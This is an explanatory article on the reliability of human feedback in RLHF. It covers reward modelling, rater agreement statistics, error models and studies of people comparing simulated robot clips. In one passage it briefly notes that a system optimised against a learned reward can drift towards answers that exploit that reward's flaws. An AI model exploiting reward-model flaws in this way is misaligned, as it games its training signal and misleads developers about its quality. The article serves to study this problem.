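# How reliable human feedback is when raters face unstructured or unfamiliar tasks

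## Human feedback, task structure and familiarity

Developers train and test many AI systems, especially chatbots, using people's judgments of their outputs. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It exists because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most people can compare two and pick one. A rater is a person who makes these judgments, also called a labeler, annotator or evaluator in the literature.

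The reliability of human feedback depends on the task and the rater. A rater comparing two sums can work out which is right. A rater comparing two research plans in an unfamiliar field will also choose one, and both choices will appear in the same form in the training data. When tasks are unstructured or unfamiliar, the developer has to judge how far to trust choices like the one between the research plans.

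### How comparisons become a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the standard sequence. Developers start with a language model trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. They then sample two or more answers from it to the same prompt, and raters judge which of two answers is better, which is called a comparison. The developers use many comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers to predict which one people will choose. Last, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

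One comparison in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on various chatbots. The question was who the South African president was. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's answer was Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source, and the rater preferred it. The reward model's training data contain only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, so they don't show whether the rater knew South African politics, looked the name up, or just liked the longer reply.

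Comparisons are popular because they are easier for people than the alternatives. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, comparisons are also often more reliable than absolute scores.

The step from choices to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, then

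P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rA − rB)))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and 95% when A's is higher by 3. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and a score has no meaning unless it is compared with another.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training minimizes the total loss over all comparisons, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

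The direction of raters' mistakes matters more than their number. Suppose 73 of every 100 careful raters prefer A. If a fifth of the workforce starts choosing at random without reading, A's share drops to about 68% and the fitted difference falls from 1 to about 0.8, but A still scores higher. These random errors fall in no particular direction, so they cancel when the developer pools many judgments. Now suppose B contains a false statement that 60 of 100 raters believe, and they choose B because of it. The fitted difference becomes −0.4. Such systematic errors go in the same direction across raters or items, so they do not cancel, and hiring ten times as many similar raters would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

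In the last stage, developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the system could otherwise drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, weighted by τ. At the optimum of this objective, the odds that the system produces A rather than B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^((rA − rB)/τ). A reward difference of 0.2, which corresponds to a near-even split of 55 raters against 45, multiplies the odds by more than seven when τ is 0.1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that seemingly minor errors in the learned reward can grow large once a system is optimised against it.

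In commercial practice, developers repeat this sequence, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them continually updating the comparisons, test prompts and reward models. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the comparisons directly instead of using a separate reward model, but they depend on raters just as much. Training on human feedback clearly has some effect, though the evidence of its success is also a set of human ratings, in which people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early system trained this way, to those of much larger models without such training.

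### What gives a task structure

A rating task is structured to the extent that it has stated criteria, a bounded input, a checkable answer and separable sub-questions. Most tasks have some of these but not all.

Stated criteria tell raters what counts, but the instruction "Choose the more helpful answer" only appears to do so. In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable.

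An input is bounded when the rater has everything they need, in an amount they can take in. This can be hard to arrange. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human-labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on such projects. One researcher had asked crowdworkers how clear the terms of service on various websites were. If he stripped out the formatting code, the raters lost the bold type and font sizes that help make a page clear, but if he left it in, they had to read around it.

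An answer is checkable if somebody can test it without relying on the impression it makes. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five properties that make work easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. A finished sudoku is easy to check, but a diet that takes a moment to propose takes years to test. Work that is slow to check becomes fast to check when somebody supplies an answer key or a good set of software tests.

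Sub-questions are separable when a rater can answer them one at a time and then add up the results. For example, a rater can check long multiplication line by line. Whether a story's ending works, however, depends on everything before it, so a rater who scores plot, style and character separately may still not know whether the ending works.

### What makes a rater familiar with it

Familiarity consists of knowing the subject, knowing the particular material, and having practice at rating. A historian who judges a summary of a book on the French Revolution knows the subject but may not have read the book, and even a historian who has read it may never have scored a summary.

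Little of a person's superior performance in one field carries over to another. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, review studies in which chess masters glanced at a board and then recalled the position. They did much better than novices when the position could have come from a real game, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. A credential in medicine is therefore weak evidence of how well someone will judge a legal argument.

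Practice makes people more accurate only when they find out how they did. In one study, when weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Forecasters make a prediction every day and learn the result within a day. Clinical psychologists, who may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was right, predict only marginally better than novices. Raters comparing chatbot answers are in a position closer to the psychologists', because in the basic procedure they don't find out whether the answer they chose was correct. Months of this work could make them faster and more consistent without making them more accurate.

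### How the two vary independently

A first-time rater with only school mathematics who checks a page of additions has a structured task and all the subject knowledge it requires. A proof in number theory gives the same rater an equally structured task, since every line must follow from earlier ones, but the rater cannot tell whether they do. A novelist judging a short story knows the craft well but has almost no structure to work with, because there are no agreed criteria and nothing to check the verdict against. A layperson judging a research plan in immunology lacks both structure and familiarity.

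Unfamiliar tasks and unstructured tasks need different remedies. A mathematician will help a novice follow a proof, but a rubric (a written list of criteria) will not. Another writing course would do little to help a novelist rate a short story. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, similarly listed sufficient domain knowledge and suitable task characteristics as separate requirements for expert competence.

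Task structure and familiarity are independent, but they can interact. Only someone who can follow a proof can check it, so an unfamiliar rater can't use part of the task's structure. Added structure can also hinder experts. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from written lists of the visible signs, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors did better when they read the list first. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list, apparently because they already had a routine for looking.

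### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is how consistently repeated judgments of the same item give the same result, whether from one rater or several. Validity is how well a judgment tracks the quality it is meant to measure. In the earlier question about South Africa, if five raters all remember Zuma as president and have missed the change of office, all five will choose "Jacob Zuma". Reliability is then as high as it can be, but the reward model receives five votes for a false answer.

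Agreement among experts does not show that they are right. Larrick and Feiler note that doctors agreed for centuries that bloodletting cured illness, although it harmed patients. One person's consistency is not proof of accuracy either. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons the same way every time but whose predictions have no connection with events. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar problem in rating, where a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives consistent ratings of something the developer did not ask for.

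Efforts to raise agreement can even reduce validity. Another researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where speakers constantly interrupt each other. Her team decided to mark longer stretches of text because they expected raters to agree more often that way. A claim about a woman's sexual history that came up three times in an exchange then counted once, although the researcher said that hearing it repeatedly affects a listener more.

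Projects rely so heavily on agreement mostly because they can calculate it. Testing validity requires an outside standard, such as gold labels (verdicts that a project treats as correct, often from experts), and a project that had a correct verdict for every item would not need raters. Several interviewees knew that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels but aimed for it anyway because outsiders expect to see it. Another simple measurement is to ask the same rater again later, but teams hardly ever do this. One interviewee responded to the idea, "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done." Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that reported asking raters again, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

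Low reliability is still a problem, because a verdict that changes from one day to the next cannot closely reflect quality. Pooling such verdicts can give a useful result if the errors are random. Agreement is therefore worth measuring, with some care over the formula, but high agreement does not show that the verdicts are correct.

### Four reasons why raters disagree

Two raters may choose differently because one of them was tired, misread a line or clicked the wrong button, or because one lacks knowledge that the other has. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024), a study of how people label names in text, separates these two cases. A closer look corrects a mistake of attention, but it does not help a rater who has never heard of Feucht, a small town in Bavaria, to recognise the word as a place name.

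Raters who know the same facts and read with the same care can also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined divided verdicts in two collections of chatbot comparisons and attributed most of them to taste or ambiguous prompts. Length contributed to disagreement in 38% of the divided pairs they sampled from one collection and 44% from the other, while errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24%. Three of the authors assigned these causes by judgment and agreed only moderately with one another. The team also found that the standard reward models they tested scored divided pairs much as they scored pairs on which raters agreed, even after training on every individual verdict. Ideally, the reward difference would be small wherever raters split.

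A rater may also have no settled view and produce one because the form requires an answer. The rating may then depend on the wording, or on which answer came first. Survey researchers have known about this behaviour since the 1960s, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it affects ratings of value-laden questions in particular.

Asking the same rater again helps to tell these cases apart, along with finding out what would change the verdict.

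| Source of disagreement | If the same rater judges again | What would resolve it | Likely effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | The verdict usually corrects itself | A closer look | Random error, which pooling reduces |
| Missing knowledge | Often the same mistake | Information, or a better-informed rater | Systematic error if many raters share the gap |
| Different values | The same verdict | A decision about whose preference counts | The majority's taste stands in for everyone's |
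| No settled view | The verdict may change with wording or order | Nothing the rater already holds | Noise, or a trace of how the question was put |

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of disagreement among raters of text, cites a finding that people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. It is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the raters were tired or undecided. Raters can also disagree because the instructions don't settle how to judge an item or because the material doesn't contain the answer. Harvey and colleagues report that some managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when the task was more likely at fault.

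## How agreement between raters is measured

The simplest measure of reliability is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. If two raters judge 100 comparisons and choose the same answer in 80 of them, their agreement rate is 80%. With three or more raters, researchers usually average the rate over all pairs of raters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites three RLHF studies in which raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time.

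These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many options the raters had and how the researchers counted ties. Two people choosing at random between A and B would agree half the time. If "tie" were a third option, equally likely to be picked, they would agree a third of the time. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which describes a large collection of chatbot answers rated by GPT-4, allowed ties in its check against human raters, so its 59.7% agreement between GPT-4 and individual people compares with 33% by chance. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available chatbots, gave a pair of raters half a point when only one of them called a tie, and reported an agreement score of 0.72.

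Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured agreement on the same data under two rules. The strict rule required two raters to give the same verdict, while the lenient rule also counted "no preference" as agreeing with any verdict. Their 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, compared 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two raters per pair. The raters agreed 59% of the time under the strict rule and 81% under the lenient one. They had also scored each answer separately, and the preferences implied by those scores agreed 54% of the time under the strict rule and 86% under the lenient one. Comparisons therefore look more reliable than separate scores under the strict rule but less reliable under the lenient one.

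### Correcting for luck

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters exceed the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement rate. Pe is the agreement rate expected if each rater kept their overall frequencies of A and B but assigned the labels to items at random. If the raters choose A with frequencies a1 and a2, then Pe = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative for agreement below it.

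Two pairs of raters can have the same agreement rate and very different kappas. In both rows below, the raters judge 100 items and agree on 80.

| Each rater's habit | Both choose A | Both choose B | They differ | Expected by luck | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A 50 times | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Chooses A 90 times | 80 | 0 | 20 | 82% | −0.11 |

The two raters in the second pair never both choose B. If B means "this answer is dangerous", each rater flagged ten answers, but they flagged none of the same ones. The 80% agreement rate does not show this.

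Kappa can also be low when raters are accurate. Suppose the correct answer is A for all 100 items and two raters are each independently right 90% of the time. They will agree on about 82 items, which is the agreement expected by chance given how often each chooses A, so kappa is about 0. For this reason, *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own outputs, reports the plain agreement rate alongside the chance-corrected figure. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Who Annotates in NLP?* when they coded what papers disclose about their raters. The corrected figure for raters' nation of origin was negative, which they attributed to how few papers reported it.

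Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, so it loses information when the ratings have an order. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. The common quadratic version equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the two raters' scores to the average squared gap expected by chance. A gap of one point counts as 1 and a gap of four points as 16. Using this measure, Zhang and colleagues found values of 0.27 and 0.39 in their two collections of chatbot comparisons.

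Cohen's formula also assumes that the same two people rate every item, whereas feedback projects usually spread the work over a pool. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, calls its use on such pools mathematically invalid, because the correction depends on how often each of two particular raters chooses each label. Fleiss' kappa uses the whole pool's frequencies instead. The two measures can give similar results. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, and the average of Cohen's kappa over pairs of experts was 0.412. Agreement varied more by topic than by formula. It was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts.

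Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset, regardless of item. For categories, disagreement is 0 or 1, and for numerical scores it is the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. For the two pairs of raters in the table, alpha is 0.60 and −0.11, the same as kappa to two decimals, so it has the same problem with rare verdicts.

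### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Scores vary because some items are better than others (Vitems), because some raters are more generous (Vraters), and for all other reasons (Vrest). For a single rater,

ICC = Vitems / (Vitems + Vraters + Vrest)

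If the project averages the scores of k raters, the last two terms shrink:

ICC of the average = Vitems / (Vitems + (Vraters + Vrest) / k)

A single-rater ICC of 0.30 rises to 0.56 when three raters' scores are averaged. The averaged figure is always higher, but it is the right one to quote only if the developer will use averaged scores. If each item in the main dataset gets one rater, the single-rater figure applies. Some versions of the ICC leave out Vraters, the variance between raters, so they don't fall when one rater always scores a point lower than another. These versions are suitable when scores are used to rank answers, but not when they decide which answers pass a fixed safety threshold.

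A low ICC can mean that the raters are careless or confused, but it can also mean that the items differ very little. Suppose differences in raters' generosity and all other noise have a total variance of 0.5. If the items have a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. If the same raters, with the same care, score a batch of similar answers with a variance of 0.1, the ICC is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.087 on one criterion, where one of three psychiatrists gave 92% of the chatbot replies the same score. Lack of spread may partly explain that low ICC.

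A project could raise its ICC by adding terrible answers that everyone scores at the bottom, but its raters would be no better at telling similar answers apart. If the reward model will have to choose between similar answers, the lower ICC for those answers alone is the relevant one. It helps to publish the typical gap between raters in points, along with how widely the items' scores vary.

| Measure | Data it suits |
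|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Any set of categories, if readers also learn the number of options and how often raters used each |
| Cohen's kappa | Two fixed raters, unordered categories |
| Weighted kappa | Two fixed raters, ordered categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | A changing pool with the same number of raters per item, unordered categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any scale, gaps in the data |
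| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, for one rater or an average |

Cut-offs for acceptable agreement are conventions, and researchers have not settled on one. The experts' 0.428 on research reports counts as "moderate" on a scale from behavioural science that many AI papers use, but it is well below the 0.67 that Krippendorff treats as the minimum for drawing conclusions. Caban argues that the behavioural scale has no special authority in AI evaluation and proposes at least 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. Under a common guideline for the ICC, values below 0.40 are poor.

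### From agreement to accuracy

With some strong assumptions, it is possible to work out how often raters are right from how often they agree. Suppose that each comparison has a correct answer and that two raters independently find it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. An agreement rate of 73% implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right when at least two raters are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%. With five raters it is about 97%. The range of 63% to 77% in Casper and colleagues implies individual accuracies of about 75% to 87%.

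When raters choose option A half the time, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.46, but three such raters together would still produce quite accurate labels.

The calculation also shows that a model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. The paper on research reports treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels, and concludes that its own model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap. But on the assumptions above, each expert is right about 83% of the time, so a model that always chose the right answer would match a single expert on 83% of pairs and the majority of three on 92%.

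A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other, even when the question has no correct answer. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer A, two raters picked at random agree about 61% of the time, but a model that always picks A agrees with a random rater 73% of the time. Similarly, in *UltraFeedback*, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three raters more often (68.6%) than with individual raters (59.7%).

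All the assumptions can fail without changing the agreement rate. If raters disagree about a poem because their tastes differ, there is no correct answer, and p does not measure accuracy. Even where a correct answer exists, items are rarely equally hard. Suppose 46% of the comparisons are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and raters guess on the rest. Two raters will agree on 73% of items, but each will be right on only 73%. A majority vote will be no more accurate, because the majority of a set of random guesses is still right only half the time.

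Shared errors reduce accuracy more than independent ones. Suppose all raters hold the same false belief about 20% of the items and make independent errors on the rest. If any two raters agree on 73% of all items, each is right about 79% of the time on the rest and 63% of the time overall. A majority vote of three raters is right 70% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 80%.

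| What lies behind 73% agreement | One rater is right | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equally hard items | 84% | 93% |
| 46% obvious items, guesses on the rest | 73% | 73% |
| The same mistake by everyone on 20% of items, independent errors on the rest | 63% | 70% |

Casper and colleagues give a realistic example of correlated mistakes, in which raters who must choose text that meets certain constraints come to prefer evasive answers with little content. Unfamiliar subjects probably make correlated mistakes more likely, since people who don't know the facts tend to rely on the same cues, such as length and confident wording.

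Without the assumptions about independence and difficulty, we can infer little about raters' accuracy from how often they agree. Whenever two raters disagree on a two-way choice, one of them is wrong. At 73% agreement they disagree on 27 items in 100, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 86.5%. It could be as low as 13.5% if they are both wrong every time they agree.

### Other checks on raters

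Since agreement between people cannot reveal a shared mistake, projects need other tests as well, although each has gaps of its own.

Repeating an item works best when the rater has forgotten the first showing. Dsouza and Kovatchev ran a similar test in which raters judged the same answers both by comparing them and by scoring them separately, at different times and in a new order. A rater's two verdicts matched 60% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which two different raters agreed on the comparisons. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters may therefore come from how or when they were asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses a looser version that needs no new ratings, looking for large gaps between the scores one rater gave to similar prompts.

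Shared calibration items are a batch that everyone rates before dividing up the rest. For *Value Imprint* (2024), a study of the human values in feedback data, five researchers coded the same 200 preferences and reached an alpha of 0.85 before starting the main work on a sample of 6,501. Such a batch reveals misread instructions early, but it measures agreement among raters who have just studied the rules together. They may agree less later unless the project mixes in more shared items.

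Small batches also give imprecise results. The 0.72 in *How Far Can Camels Go?* comes from 119 examples, so the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points.

Gold labels test validity directly if the labels are right. *Play Favorites* had a separate team of experts rate some items three times and used the lowest and highest ratings as an acceptable range. Where experts differ, a range reflects their judgments better than a single "correct" score. The project also used attention checks, which are answers written to deserve a low rating. It removed raters who repeatedly failed these checks, and average accuracy on them in the final data was over 97%. This is good evidence that the remaining raters were reading the answers, but a rater who can spot a deliberately bad answer may still be unable to choose between two plausible ones.

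Projects can also ask raters how sure they are. Stated confidence is useful only if raters are right more often when they say they are sure. Developers can check this against gold labels, where verdicts given with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. Confidence is different from strength of preference, because a rater can be certain that one answer is only slightly better. Confidence ratings also do little to catch false beliefs that raters hold firmly.

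### Estimating each rater's accuracy

Gold labels are expensive, and Dawid and Skene published a statistical method in 1979 that is designed to work without them. The Dawid-Skene model treats the correct answer to each item as unknown and gives each rater a table of error rates that lists the probability of each verdict for each true answer. The table can describe, for example, a rater who catches nearly all the bad answers but also rejects many good ones.

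Fitting the model usually starts from the majority verdict on each item. The algorithm treats these verdicts as provisional answers and calculates how often each rater departs from them. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer:

P(true answer is j) ∝ (frequency of j) × (each rater's probability of giving their verdict if j is true, multiplied together)

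The two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing. Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% for one rater and 60% for each of two others, and A and B are equally common. If the first rater says A and the other two say B, the odds on A are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being correct even though most of the raters chose B.

Raters' accuracies can be estimated without knowing the correct answers, from how often each pair of raters agrees. If two raters have accuracies p and q and make independent errors, their agreement rate a satisfies 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). For example, if one of three raters agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time, there are three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% solve them, but so do 10%, 40% and 40%. Starting the estimate from the majority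 vote in effect assumes that raters are right more often than wrong.

This method also fails when raters share errors, and it can then produce worse labels than a plain vote. Suppose the two weaker raters have the same misconceptions and agree with each other 90% of the time, but are only 60% accurate. The equations would estimate their accuracy at about 95% and the best rater's at 59%. A developer who trusted these estimates would give the most weight to the two raters who share the misconceptions.

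A simpler correction, discussed by Liu and colleagues, is to give each rater a rationality parameter in the reward model. This parameter can multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. When the reward difference is 1, reducing the parameter from 1 to 0.2 lowers the chance that a rater chooses the better answer from 73% to 55%, and the model learns less from that rater's choices. A positive parameter can account for random error, but not for a rater who reliably prefers the worse answer.

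### How often papers publish agreement figures

Many papers report no measure of agreement between raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers at the main language-processing venues. They found no agreement measure for 502 of 766 tasks (66%) from 2018 to 2021, and for 1,103 of 1,901 (58%) from 2022 to 2025. The true rate of omission is lower, because some of those tasks had a single rater and agreement could not be measured. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's outputs gave less detail about the rating process than papers that used them to build datasets.

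Other surveys give different rates depending on what they count. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) surveyed machine learning papers in social computing and found that 70% of the 37 papers in which several raters judged the same items reported an agreement figure. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found agreement figures for 48% of datasets in which people labelled material and 31% of those in which they wrote text. It also advises against publishing percentage agreement alone. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 had no chance-corrected agreement figure, though he chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems.

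None of these surveys gives a separate rate for feedback used to train chatbots. Jafari and colleagues write that most major RLHF papers don't report agreement statistics in their methods, citing a survey by Casper and colleagues. Casper and colleagues ask developers to disclose how consistent their raters are, but their discussion of feedback and transparency doesn't include a count of how many do.

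## Comparing clips of simulated robots and games

Simulated robots and video games come with a programmed score, so researchers can check people's choices against it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such tasks to test whether people with little background could train an agent, a program that acts in an environment. They hid the score from the agent during training, then used it to measure how much the agent had learned.

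### A few seconds per pair

The raters were mostly contractors who had never seen these simulations. They watched two clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and chose the one in which "better things happen". They could also click "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. They took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. The team used 700 comparisons for each of eight robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games, and no task took more than about five hours of human time.

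The task was unfamiliar but quite structured. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, raters were instructed to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. Contractors played a game for five minutes before rating it. The researchers also removed the penalties for large joint forces from the robots' true reward, because those forces aren't visible in a video.

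For comparison, the team trained other agents with a simulated rater, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human comparisons were half as efficient as simulated ones at worst and equally efficient at best. On most games, agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as those trained on the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse, and they often matched agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may come from rater mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same training run, or the contractors' uneven pace, which bunched the labels together.

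Agents learned better from human feedback than from the simulated rater on Ant, a walking robot, and Enduro, a racing game. The instructions for Ant asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn. In Enduro, an untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by accident, so the true score gives it little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The results for Ant and Enduro show that raters who depart from the true reward can still give good feedback.

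Each human result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be luck. One of the authors also rated the clips for two of the robot tasks. An agent's final score is only indirect evidence about its raters, because it doesn't show how often they chose the better clip.

Clip length affected how well people could judge. Raters needed a while to understand what was happening in very short clips, but beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to clip length. The team tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a study where people rated clips one at a time. Clips of 50 steps were too short to judge Hopper, so the researchers allowed up to 200, although longer clips make it harder to learn a reward. Participants rated 274 clips of two robots in about an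 hour, or roughly 13 seconds per clip.

### Raters who make more mistakes on close calls

Research in this area usually models raters with the Bradley-Terry formula, which multiplies the reward difference between two clips by β, the rationality parameter from the previous section. When one clip's reward is higher by 1, a rater with β = 2 has an 88% chance of choosing it, compared with 55% for a rater with β = 0.2. A majority vote would need about 140 independent raters with β = 0.2 to be as accurate on that pair as one rater with β = 2. If the difference were 10, however, a single rater with β = 0.2 would also be right 88% of the time.

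Under this formula, raters almost never make mistakes on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues expected people to keep making some, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random however large the reward difference. With this assumption, the reward model changes less in response to a mistake. If a rater clicks the wrong clip when the reward difference is 6, the loss is about 3.0, compared with 6.0 under the plain formula.

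If β is the same for every rater and every pair, its value makes no practical difference, because doubling β and halving all the rewards gives the same predictions. It matters when some raters are better than others, or when the same rater is better on some pairs than others.

### The expertise problem

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on both the rater and the pair. They simulated four raters, each specialising in a different region of the agent's possible behaviour. A rater's β was 1 at the centre of their specialty and fell towards zero further away. Some pairs lay outside every rater's specialty. For example, if one rater understood slow movement and another fast movement, neither would be reliable when comparing a slow clip with a fast one.

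Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained agents to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk, using PEBBLE, a leading algorithm at the time for learning from comparisons. PEBBLE doesn't distinguish between raters, so in the basic version a randomly chosen rater judged each pair. In the other versions, each pair went to the rater with the highest β for it. They also varied whether the algorithm picked pairs on which several copies of the reward model made differing predictions, pairs of similar clips (which are more likely to fall within one specialty), or pairs that scored well on both measures.

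| Who judges the pair | How the algorithm picks pairs | Pole balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rater | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Best rater for the pair | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Best rater for the pair | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Best rater for the pair | Both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The figures are the average final reward over five runs and the standard deviation. On the walking task, asking the right rater more than tripled the reward. The gain on pole balancing is less certain, because the standard deviation was almost as large as the difference between the two averages. Picking similar clips worked worse on pole balancing than picking clips by disagreement, possibly because the reward model learns little from clips that are too similar.

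The best-rater versions received every rater's β for every pair, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people. Their experiment therefore measures how much a developer could gain from knowing these values, and they leave the problem of estimating them to later work. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies a similar model to chatbot conversations, with a separate β for each rater on each category of question. Its algorithm chooses both the question and the rater, but it also relies on known β values.

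### What simulated raters leave out

Researchers use simulated raters because real ones are slow and expensive. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list what simulated raters leave out. People get tired or distracted, misunderstand the goal, answer late, and sometimes click the same option repeatedly to finish sooner. They may also give a different answer when they see the same pair again. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in this type of work or how distraction affects the quality of feedback.

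Some simulated raters do make mistakes. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, includes raters that choose with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula, occasionally reverse an answer, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip some pairs, or call a tie when two clips score about the same. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still adapts these models to test its method. Only the extra weight on the end of a clip resembles a systematic error, and none of the models represents a rater who has misunderstood the goal.

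Human raters can contradict the true reward more often than random guessing would. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two sets of human comparisons from a simulated task involving a pen, 60% and 55% of the choices contradicted the true reward. The paper treats this as noise, and reports that when the researchers added random errors to labels for a different task, all the methods they tested got worse as the error rate approached 50%. But pure guessing would contradict the true reward only about half the time, and no positive β can produce a higher rate. Unless the 60% is due to chance in sampling, the raters were probably judging by something other than the programmed reward.

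Raters may be judging how the movement looks. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes pairs in which most raters preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. The five volunteers in that study could see each clip's total reward above the animation, as a reference for ambiguous pairs. They sometimes chose against this number, but on close pairs they may have copied it, which would make their labels match the true reward more often than unaided judgments would. Whether the choices against the number count as errors depends on whether the developer wants a high reward or graceful movement.

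### Clips that people cannot tell apart

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) rated clips themselves in *CLARIFY* to measure how people handle close pairs. The clips were 1.5 seconds long, the instructions listed the criteria in order of priority, and raters could skip a pair if they saw no clear difference. As the gap in true reward between two clips got smaller, the raters skipped more pairs and got more of the remaining ones wrong.

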